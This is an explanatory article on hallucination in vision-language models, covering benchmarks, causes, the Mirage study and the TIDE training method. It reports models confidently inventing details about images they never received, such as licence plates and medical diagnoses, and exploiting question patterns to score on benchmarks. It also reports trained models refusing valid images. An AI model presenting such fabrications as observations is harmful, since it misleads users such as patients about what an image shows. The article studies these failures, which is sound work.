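# Hallucination in vision-language models, and reducing it with retrieval, step-by-step reasoning and checked citations

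## What a vision-language model does and what counts as a hallucination

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents and charts, and answer questions about pictures. Researchers also call them multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and openly downloadable families such as Qwen and Gemma are all VLMs.

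Vision-language models (VLMs) write fluently about almost any picture, but sometimes the picture does not support what they write. Researchers call this hallucination. Developers have tried to reduce it by making models reason in steps, giving them documents to consult, and requiring citations that a second program can check. How much these methods can help depends on where unsupported statements come from, which depends on how a VLM produces a sentence.

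### From pixels to words

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 × 16 pixels each, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It then mixes information between the vectors, so that the vector for a patch of brown scales also carries information about the fish around it. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model also handles each one as a vector, so an image and a question can be part of the same sequence.

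*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. An image of 896 × 896 pixels yields a grid of 64 × 64 patches, or 4,096 vectors. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each representing a square of 56 × 56 pixels. In a photo of a whole fish, the mouth could easily fit inside one such square.

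Other systems balance detail against the number of tokens differently. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network, the merger, that compresses each block of 2 × 2 visual features into one token. To keep finer visual information, the model also feeds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, current Claude models treat each block of 28 × 28 pixels as one visual token, so a picture of 1000 × 1000 pixels uses 1,296 tokens. Larger pictures may be shrunk first. Claude 4.7 and later models reduce a photo of 3840 × 2160 pixels to 2576 × 1449, and older ones reduce it to 1456 × 819. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra. At that model's "high" detail setting, an image of 2048 × 2048 pixels is reduced to 1600 × 1600 to stay within 2,500 patches, while the "original"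 setting keeps its full size. Some details that a person can see in a photo may therefore be lost before the language model processes it.

What happens next is ordinary text generation. In Qwen 2.5 VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, the image vectors simply go into the language model's context like the vector of any other token. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and whatever it has written so far. It picks one token, appends it and repeats. With v for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of these single steps:

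p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

(Every probability in the formula is also conditioned on the question's tokens, omitted here for brevity.) Each new word depends on the model's own earlier words as well as on the image. No step in the procedure checks the finished sentence against the image.

The language model in a VLM has often been trained extensively before any images are introduced. Qwen3-VL's developers joined an existing language model to an existing encoder. They first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all the parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more. Qwen3-VL's successor, Qwen3.5, is trained natively on mixed text, images and video, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Both approaches give the model a large store of parametric knowledge, which is knowledge acquired in training rather than taken from the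 input.

### A fish, and where it feeds

Suppose a photo shows a fish with its mouth on the underside of its head, and the question is where the fish feeds. A good answer is "on the bottom". That answer depends on an observation (the mouth points down), a fact (fish with such mouths feed on the bottom) and an inference (so this fish feeds on the bottom).

Only the photo can support the observation, because no encyclopedia shows which way this particular fish's mouth points. A picture of one motionless fish is no evidence about the feeding habits of a whole group, so support for the fact has to come from a text or from parametric knowledge. The inference needs no new evidence, but the observation and the fact must both be supported, and the conclusion must follow from them.

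Many VLMs write out such intermediate claims before they answer, producing a reasoning chain, or chain-of-thought. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) divides the chain into perception steps, which report what is in the image, and reasoning steps, which build on what earlier steps established. "Inference step" is a less ambiguous name for the second kind. The paper checks only perception steps against the image. The general fact about fish does not fit this scheme well. It does not refer to the photo, so it counts as an inference step, but it can be false in a way that checking the logic would not reveal.

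Retrieval is one way to supply the fact. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents or images outside the model and adds what it finds to the model's input as evidence. For the fish, it might fetch a paragraph from a fish anatomy textbook that explains what a mouth on the underside usually means, but the model still has to interpret the photo.

A citation is a marker that ties a claim to a particular passage, image region or stretch of video. In the fish answer, "the mouth points down" might carry a box drawn around the head, and the statement about feeding might carry the number of the textbook paragraph. A model generates these markers the same way it generates any other token, so the presence of a citation is little evidence that the claim is supported. The cited source still has to be checked. A verifier is a model or procedure that judges whether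 the evidence supports the claim. It can be a second VLM, and it can be wrong.

A verifier checks whether the evidence entails the claim, meaning that if the evidence is true, the claim must be true too. "Fish with a mouth on the underside of the head feed on the bottom", together with the observation, entails the answer. "Many fish with such a mouth feed on the bottom" does not, since plenty of sharks have their mouths underneath and hunt in open water. A passage about the jaw muscles of bottom-feeding fish may be on topic and still entail nothing about the fish in the photo. Entailment also runs in only one direction, so the fact that a fish feeds on the bottom does not entail that its mouth points down. Evidence can entail a claim without being correct, so a textbook with an error in it entails false claims. Everyday evidence rarely meets a strict logical standard, so in practice the test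 is usually whether a careful reader would accept the claim based on the evidence.

*CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) combines retrieval, step-by-step reasoning and citation checking in a loop. If a claim fails verification, the system searches again. This can work only if there is a clear definition of an unsupported claim.

### What a visual hallucination is, and its neighbours

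A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. Uppaal and colleagues report that the literature usually defines it as a deviation between a model's output and the visual content, which leaves open whether a statement counts if the image neither confirms nor refutes it. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) had already distinguished two kinds of hallucination in image captions. It calls a hallucination intrinsic when the caption names something incorrect or definitely absent, and extrinsic when nobody could verify the thing from the image. For the fish photo, "The mouth is on top of the head" would be intrinsic and "The fish is carrying eggs" would be extrinsic. Both count as hallucinations because the photo supports neither. A claim is grounded if it rests on identifiable evidence in the image or in a text.

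Several other failures produce wrong or doubtful answers to the fish question without being visual hallucinations.

A vision-language model may have learned something false about the world. For example, it may correctly write that the mouth of a fish in a photo points down, but wrongly add that fish with such mouths feed at the surface. The photo has no bearing on the second claim, so describing the photo more accurately would not correct it.

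With retrieval, a model may attribute to a text something the text does not contain. Suppose the textbook paragraph covers mouth positions, but the model writes that, according to the paragraph, the fish eats snails at night. This answer lacks faithfulness to its source, which means saying only what the source supports. Even if the fish does eat snails at night, a reader who trusted the attribution would be misled about what the paragraph says.

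A reasoning error can occur even when every premise is correct. For example, a model might correctly state that a fish's mouth points down and that such fish feed on the bottom, then conclude that this one feeds at the surface. Uppaal and colleagues show a real case in which a model describes the image faithfully but then reasons to the wrong answer.

Finally, a mirage is a confident description of an image the model never received. If the upload fails and the model still describes the fish's mouth, the description can't contradict the picture, because there isn't one. A mirage looks the same as a visual hallucination to the reader, but checking for one means finding out whether the model received an image.

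The categories are not always this distinct. "This is a sturgeon" combines an observation about shape with knowledge of what sturgeons look like, and if it is wrong, the error may be in either one. It makes sense to split such a sentence, where possible, into claims that can each be settled with a single kind of evidence.

### Hard cases

**A true guess about something hidden.** In one photo, weeds cover a fish's tail. The model writes that the tail is forked, and later photos show that it is. The statement is still an extrinsic visual hallucination, because the first photo did not support it. Someone who relies on the model for what the photo shows has been given a guess presented as an observation, and the next guess may be false. "Fish like this usually have a forked tail" would have been a different claim, about fish in general, which could be checked in a book. The definition depends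 on how the statement relates to the image, not on how the model arrived at it, so a blind guess about something plainly visible is not a hallucination if it happens to match.

A model can give the right answer and still hallucinate a detail. Here the model correctly answers "on the bottom", but it also mentions four whiskers under the snout that the photo does not show. Hallucinations should therefore be counted claim by claim, because accuracy on final answers will miss some of them. Uppaal and colleagues found that whether a model's final answer was correct corresponded only weakly to whether its reasoning chain was faithful to the image. One of the models they examined, ThinkLite-VL, reached correct answers through visual details that were not in the image.

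A model can hallucinate by accepting a false premise in the question. Suppose a user asks what the diver beside the fish is holding, but the photo shows no diver. If the model replies "a camera", it has asserted that there is a diver with a camera, and the photo supports neither. This statement is as unsupported as if the model had invented the diver unprompted. The user's mention of a diver matters only for explaining the error, since agreeing with the user is a different cause from misperceiving the photo. Test designers also treat such answers as hallucinations. For example, MMHal-Bench, a hallucination benchmark that *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) uses, includes questions with deliberately misleading premises.

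If the photo is so blurred that the fish's head is a smudge, "The mouth points down" may still be true of the fish, but the photo no longer shows it. The supported answer is that the mouth's direction can't be determined from the photo. Support comes in degrees, so "The mouth seems to point down" might be fair even when "The mouth points down" is not. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic warns that Claude may hallucinate on low-quality, rotated or very small images.

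The blurred photo may be blurred only in the model's input. If the system shrank a sharp photo before processing it, the mouth may still be clear to the user. The user's image is the better standard for judging the answer, because the user can compare the two. By that standard, a model that misreports the mouth has hallucinated, probably because the image lost resolution.

### CHAIR and POPE

The first measures dealt with something much coarser than the position of a mouth: whether an object named in the text is in the picture at all. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It uses photos from MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined and labelled objects from 80 categories. A program splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars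 and uses a list of synonyms to map words onto the categories, so that "player" counts as a person. It takes the objects really present from two places, the labelled outlines and the captions that people wrote for the same photo. Each corrects the other. The outlines include dining tables but not coffee tables, for instance, while human captions leave out much of what is in a scene. Two ratios follow:

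CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One model in the study captioned a photo "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photo showed no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions is hallucinated, so CHAIRᵢ is 0.33 and CHAIRₛ is 1. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard metric of similarity to human captions, while another model's correct caption scored 0.54. On the usual test images, the models of that time hallucinated an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions.

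CHAIR scores are sensitive to how much a model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave the early open VLM LLaVA two nearly equivalent prompts. LLaVA had a CHAIRᵢ of 10.5% when asked to "generate a short caption", but wrote longer texts and scored 18.8% when asked for "a brief description". A model can therefore lower its score by describing less, so *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* reports CHAIR alongside the F1 score, which also falls when a caption leaves things out.

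Li and colleagues proposed to ask instead of parse. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), puts questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and reads off yes or no. It uses 500 MSCOCO photos with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. There are three ways to choose the absent ones:

- in the random setting, from all absent objects at random;
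- in the popular setting, the objects most frequent in the whole dataset;
- in the adversarial setting, the objects that most often appear together with what is in the photo, such as a keyboard where there is a laptop and a mouse.

The main score is again F1. Precision P is the share of "yes" answers that are right, recall R is the share of objects in the image that get a "yes", and F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R). InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, scored 89.3 in the random setting, 83.5 in the popular one and 78.5 in the adversarial one. This decline suggests that models tend to answer "yes" about objects that are usually there.

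An F1 score in the high sixties on POPE is no evidence that a model used the image, because a model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. MultiModal-GPT did this in two of the three settings, and LLaVA, which answered "yes" at least 95% of the time, scored only a little higher.

Some of the labels are also wrong or ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 photos. Among the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% were wrong (a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, for example) and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among the "no" questions, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Most of the ambiguous cases depend on what a word covers, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear". With corrected labels and the ambiguous questions removed, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth of 17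 models by average F1. Many models also got more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions right, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

Both measures remain in use. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reports them for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models from 2023. Gains on such models may not carry over to current ones. Even a perfect score would cover only a small part of the definition. Neither CHAIR nor the usual form of POPE would catch the error about the fish photo, because "fish" is not one of the 80 categories and neither test checks where a mouth is.

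### MIOH: several images at once

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended the test in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR. Their benchmark, MIOH, covers the number of objects, their attributes ("red car") and their positions ("dog next to a cat") as well as their existence. It also includes questions about several images together, which require gathering information from all the images ("What is the total count of cars across all images?"), comparing them ("Which image contains more cars?") or finding a particular one ("In which image are exactly three zebras present?"). Combining the tasks with these patterns gave 26 question types.

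The questions are multiple-choice and include "None of the above" as an option. Min and colleagues generated more than 26,000 automatically and had three annotators review each one. About 20,000 passed the review, and from those they selected a balanced set of 3,484 questions on 11,732 images. To limit label errors, they used a corrected version of the MSCOCO annotations for existence and counting. They also restricted counting questions to images with at most five objects, because they found that the labels become unreliable in crowded scenes.

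Three controlled changes then made the questions harder. "Hard positives" contain the object, but it is small or partly covered. "Hard negatives" lack the object but show a setting that suggests it, such as a kitchen without a frying pan. The third change raises the number of images to eight. The table gives the average accuracy of all 29 models and the accuracy of the two best, in percent.

| Task | All models | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All models, eight images | GPT-5, eight images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, eight images |
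|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 49.4 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 30.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |
| Counting | 25.4 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 40.0 |
| Attribute | 32.4 | 57.8 | 57.9 | 26.9 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| Position | 37.3 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 22.2 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| Overall | 36.1 | 63.1 | 64.4 | – | – | – |

Existence, the only thing CHAIR and POPE measure, was the easiest task, so a good score on it is weak evidence of performance on the others. The average score over all models fell from 62.4% on easy existence questions to about 52% on hard positives and hard negatives, and to 30.0% with eight images. Qwen2-VL-7B, the best open model overall at 49.1%, fell from 87.3% on easy existence questions to 30.7% with eight images. Larger models did better on easy questions, but size had almost no correlation with how well a model maintained its performance under the harder conditions. Counting scores barely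 declined under those conditions, but they started near chance, so this is not evidence of robustness.

An accuracy of 36.1% does not mean that models hallucinate in 64% of what they write, because the questions are hard by design and a wrong choice can reflect something other than invention. Accuracy was lowest on questions that ask for one particular image, averaging 34.2%, and 26.7% when those questions concerned attributes. Min and colleagues conclude that models often recognize that, for example, a red car is somewhere in the set but name the wrong image. The definition covers this error because the answer is an unsupported statement about the image named, but the fault may lie in keeping track of the images. A missed object counts as a hallucination only if the model makes a false statement about it, such as answering that there is no bench when there is one. A caption that leaves out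 the bench makes no claim about it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were leading models of 2025, and their scores cannot be assumed to hold for their successors. The weaknesses may well persist. OpenAI still lists approximate counts, poor spatial localisation and incorrect descriptions among the limitations in its documentation for models up to GPT-6 Astra, but does not say how often they occur.

In the study's most informative experiment, Min and colleagues asked whether an object was in any of a set of images, then asked about each of the same images separately and combined the answers. Asking separately was more accurate for every model they compared, even though a single false "yes" can make the combined answer wrong. With a 5% chance of a false "yes" per image, eight images without the object would produce at least one about a third of the time. The models could evidently recognise more in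 these images than they reported when shown them together. Min and colleagues attribute the loss to combining information across images, though difficulty with longer inputs alone would produce the same pattern.

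## Why fluent answers depart from the image

The last experiment by Min and colleagues showed that models can recognise an object in a picture and still fail to report it, so weak perception cannot explain every visual hallucination. Researchers have proposed other causes. A model may answer based on what is usually true instead of what the image shows, its training may never have penalised answers without visual evidence, or the question may presuppose something false. More than one cause can contribute to the same wrong answer.

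### What is usually there

After the words "a kitchen with a stove, a sink and a", a language model is likely to give "microwave" a high probability, whatever the kitchen in the photo contains. An expectation that comes from text patterns alone is a language prior. Most of the time it helps, because most kitchens resemble other kitchens. An ideal predictor would combine it with the image like this:

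odds(microwave | text, image) = odds(microwave | text) × [p(image | microwave, text) ÷ p(image | no microwave, text)]

The ratio in brackets measures how much better the image fits a kitchen with a microwave than one without. If the text alone puts the odds of a microwave at 3 to 1, and the image fits a kitchen without one thirty times better, the odds fall to 1 to 10. If the visual tokens don't indicate whether there is a microwave, the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. VLMs do not explicitly carry out this calculation, but it distinguishes two sources of error. A model can give the prior too much weight, or it can have too little visual evidence to counter it.

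In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested the first with pictures that contradict common knowledge. They had an image generator draw 554 pairs, such as an ordinary rabbit and the same rabbit with four ears, and checked each pair by hand. Then they asked 16 VLMs how many ears, wheels or legs there were. A majority vote of human annotators was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones.

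On altered pictures, 77% of the models' wrong answers gave the usual number. If the models were just bad at counting, their wrong answers would spread over many numbers. Models also missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for 64–67% of the pictures with something missing, compared with 22–36% of those with something extra.

Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", changed almost nothing. The models apparently recognise the subject from the picture and then take the number from parametric knowledge. The image itself triggers the expectation, so this is not strictly a language prior. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy on those images by only 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.

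The problem persists with simpler questions. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models answered questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They were right about every original picture but averaged 25.11% accuracy on altered ones, including a five-legged puma.

Models do not always favour their priors over the image. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), models named the colour of "this" object correctly more than 80% of the time, even when the colour was unusual. When asked what colour most such objects are, they often gave the colour in the picture, so the image overrode the prior. These results may differ from those for the five-legged puma because an unusual colour covers the whole object, while a fifth leg is a detail that a model can miss once it has recognised the animal.

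### Relying on words already written

Each word of an answer depends on the words before it, so an early guess can make later ones more likely. Once a model has written "kitchen" and "stove", for example, those words raise the probability of "microwave". *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) presents a hallucination detector based on this idea. Its hypothesis is that an object is probably hallucinated if its name depends heavily on the words generated so far, called the "prelim", and little on the image.

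Mutual information expresses the second half of this precisely. With H for uncertainty (entropy), the image's contribution to the next token is

I = H(next token | question, prelim) − H(next token | question, prelim, image)

If I is close to zero, the image has hardly affected the choice of word. But estimating the first term is slow because it requires rerunning the model with many other images in place of the real one. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues used one image per object category, or 80 for MSCOCO.

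The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) is a substitute that takes less computation. For each new token, a language model gives every earlier token an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. PAS is the share of this weight that goes to the prelim in the model's first layer. The rest goes to the image, the question and a marker at the start of the sequence.

The main tests used three open models with 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, to describe photos in detail. PAS had an average AUROC of 85.0%, meaning that a randomly chosen hallucinated object scored higher than a randomly chosen real one 85% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the best rival method, which uses attention to the image, reached 80.3%. Clark (2026), in *Seeing Or Guessing?*, quotes one of the developers as saying that PAS works with "major existing vision-language models". The PAS paper makes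 a narrower claim, covering only whether objects exist and leaving open whether the score works for question answering.

PAS is more convincing as a way to detect hallucinations than as an explanation of them. In the first layer, attention to the question predicted hallucinations about as well as attention to the prelim (84.7% against 84.8%). The attention shares must add up to 1, so they tend to move together, and it is hard to say which one matters. The prelim also grows with every word, so PAS may partly measure how late in the description an object appears. Similarly, in long reasoning chains, a model's attention to the image can fade as its own text accumulates.

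Other studies disagree about how attention differs between real and hallucinated objects. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports that attention spreads thinly over the image when a model hallucinates an object and concentrates on one area when the object is real. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found instead that both kinds of object drew equally strong attention to specific regions in layers 20–27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. PAS relies on the first layer, so it may be compatible with this result. Still, too little attention to the image doesn't fully explain why models hallucinate.

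### Detail lost in the encoder

Wang, Yang and colleagues then examined the model's representations of those regions using Logit Lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate vectors into words. Where the photo showed a suitcase, the vectors decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When the model hallucinated a cell phone, it was attending to a blurry patch on the ground whose vectors did not decode to a phone.

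Wang, Yang and colleagues then masked the regions that had drawn the most attention and had the model describe the image again. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared from the description, including a "bowl" that the model had apparently derived from a round, ceramic-looking area. The other third stayed, and the model's attention moved to another part of the image. A typical example is a microwave in a kitchen that has none. The researchers attribute the hallucinations that disappeared to visual uncertainty, and those that stayed to objects that usually occur together.

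In this one older model, weak visual evidence seems to cause more object hallucinations than co-occurrence does. The encoder is a plausible source, since shrinking and compressing the image can remove detail before it reaches the language model. The lower scores on small and partly covered objects in MIOH fit this explanation. But masking cannot show that the encoder lost detail, because the patch on the ground may look just as unclear to a person, and covering part of a scene can change the new description for other reasons.

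CounterCount offers some evidence that the detail survives encoding. Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the parts being counted was 35.2% higher when it counted correctly than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing that attention added no information, yet it raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that models have the evidence but underuse it. This seems right for the answers that changed. However, 3.3 points is small compared with a drop of 42, especially as the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Losses in the encoder could still explain much of the drop. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier on the visual tokens alone and see whether it can tell four ears from two.

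### The Mirage study

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), a study from Stanford University, used a more radical test in which models were asked about images that were not attached. The test, Phantom-0, consists of 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", ten in each of 20 categories. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned that the image was missing or expressed some uncertainty.

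All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Telling them to base statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. Mirages were less frequent in chat interfaces than through APIs, but adding a line that announced one attachment raised the chat rate to a similar level.

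The models gave specific replies without an image. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading BYR 3342 and a crowd of 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, again without supplying one. In the combined answers, diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were much more common than normal findings. If a patient's image fails to upload, such an answer could alarm them.

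The second part of the study used six established benchmarks and four models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For each pair of model and benchmark, Asadi and colleagues calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. One of the six benchmarks, MMMU-Pro, had already been through a filter meant to exclude questions that text-only models can answer.

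These percentages are inflated because guessing also earns points. The questions in VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, are all yes-or-no in the version used, so a model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%. The paper also states that the accuracy gained from images never exceeded the accuracy without them, but its own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, where accuracy was 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them.

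ReXVQA is a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers, without the images. On held-out questions it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled those of models with access to the X-rays. A model can therefore score highly on ReXVQA without using the X-rays. The result is not evidence that a text model can diagnose patients, because the model had trained on questions of the same kind, and these evidently contain regularities that give away many answers.

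Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. On all three benchmarks they tried, its accuracy was lower than when they removed the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without being told in 23 of 30 subjects, and lower in five. They infer that the model has two modes of operation, and that in "mirage mode", when it answers as if it could see the image, it exploits hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. The difference may simply come from the change in the prompt's wording, and they tested only one model. Whatever the reason, benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that need no image, and this method will miss some of them.

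The proposed remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Much of that decline may come from the filter itself. MicroVQA's questions have up to five options, and with five, at least one of three models guessing at random would be right about 49% of the time. GPT-5.1's remaining score is below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

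### What removing the image proves

Removing the image shows that models often fail to detect or report that it is missing, and that they can answer many benchmark questions from the text. It does not show that they fail to use the image when they have it. Without a photo, a model might answer that a fish feeds on the bottom because most fish in such questions do, then give the same answer with the photo because of where the mouth points. Only the second answer would be grounded in the image. Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images.

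Changing an image reveals more about how a model uses it than removing it does. CounterCount takes this approach and finds that models' answers matched the altered image about half the time, so the image affects the answers, but less than it should.

Another approach is to examine a model's internal activations while the image is present. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, June 2026) does this with two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. It labels an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model's response without the image stated that it could not see one. It then trains probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish the two kinds of answer using those activations.

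To keep the probes from learning only the topic of a question, the researchers paired two phrasings of the same question about the same image, one that led to a mirage-like answer and one that did not. Across three benchmarks combined, a linear probe on the main stream of activations was right 72.2% of the time for Ovis and 61.2% for Qwen. A classifier given only the words of the answers was right 64.9% and 52.2% of the time. The activations therefore seem to contain some information that the text does not, but the margin is modest.

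Another probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached up to 98% accuracy. This is less impressive because that difference contains much of the information that determined the labels.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from textual biases without using the visual content. In the other, it forms something like a spurious image internally and answers as if it had seen it. Their main evidence is that mirages were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, where the wording of the question gives little help. They measured that help as the change in the log-probability of the correct answer when Ovis received the question instead of a bare "What is the answer?" The average was −0.41 for VQA-RAD and 1.20 for MMMU-Pro. If they are right, cleaning up the text of a dataset could prevent only the first kind. The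 researchers acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis, and the evidence is correlational. The labels also have the same weakness as those in the original study, because a model that looks at the photo and confirms its first guess would still count as mirage-like.

### A training objective that permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that the usual training objective does little to discourage models from answering without evidence. They set out this argument as two propositions in October 2026.

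In training, a VLM receives an image V and a question Q, and its loss is smaller the more probability it gives to the correct answer A. The lowest average loss a model can reach is H(A | Q, V) if it uses the image and H(A | Q) if it ignores it. The difference is the mutual information between answer and image, given the question:

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

If the wording of a yes-or-no question already makes "yes" 90% likely, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so even a perfect reading of the image can reduce the loss by at most that amount. If the wording gives no hint of the answer, the possible reduction is 1 bit. When the question makes the answer predictable, a model that ignores the image therefore has almost as low a loss as one that uses it.

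The second proposition concerns inputs that training leaves out. If every training example has a matching image, the loss never depends on what the model does with a blank or unrelated one. No example rewards it for declining, and none penalises it for answering. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

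The sum is over all possible images. This would explain why medical mirages include so many diseases, since people tend to take and publish medical images when something is wrong.

The first proposition shows only that the objective allows a model to ignore images, not that it makes the model do so. Even if using the image lowers the loss only slightly, a model with enough training should learn to use it. The argument also covers only this loss, while developers of leading models commonly add reinforcement learning.

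The second proposition has better evidence, because the researchers changed the training data and measured the effect. Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 44.7% of blank or wrong images in their development set. Training it on valid examples alone raised the rate to 96.4%. When they added blank images with instructions to decline, the model stopped inventing content for blank images but still did so for 91.6% of wrong ones. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate at 77.3%. Evidently the model has to be trained on invalid images to learn how to handle them.

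The full method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connection between encoder and language model to distinguish the correct image for a question from incorrect ones. The second shows the model each question four times: with its own image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model learns to answer when given the correct image and decline otherwise. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on ten open models, repeating some with different random seeds, for 15 runs in total. On 1,000 held-out questions, the mirage rate for invalid images fell from a range of 0.450–0.882 to 0.029–0.181.

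Averaged over four seeds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same field. Such wrong images include scans of the wrong patient, which are probably more dangerous than blank images.

The trained models also refused some valid images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, ranging from 3.5% to 25.0% across seeds. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but refused 44.3% of valid images. Its accuracy on valid images was 35.9%, compared with 52.9% for the stock model. An adjustment after training can shift this trade-off but does not remove it.

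TIDE made no measurable difference on HallusionBench (56.7% against 56.2%), which tests whether models depend on what an image shows. Training a model to reject a wrong image apparently does not make it describe the right one more accurately.

### Rates for newer models

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including some newer than those in the Stanford study. It used about 19,000 combinations of questions and images, a quarter with the correct image and the rest with an invalid one, either blank or unrelated. The paper divides the number of mirages by all inputs, so its published rates cannot exceed 75%. The table converts them to percentages of the invalid images. The last column shows how often models accepted an invalid image as related when they had to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank as well as answer the question.

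| Model | Ordinary question | Asked to classify the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4 | 15.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.9 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.1 | 13.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 98.5 | 80.9 |

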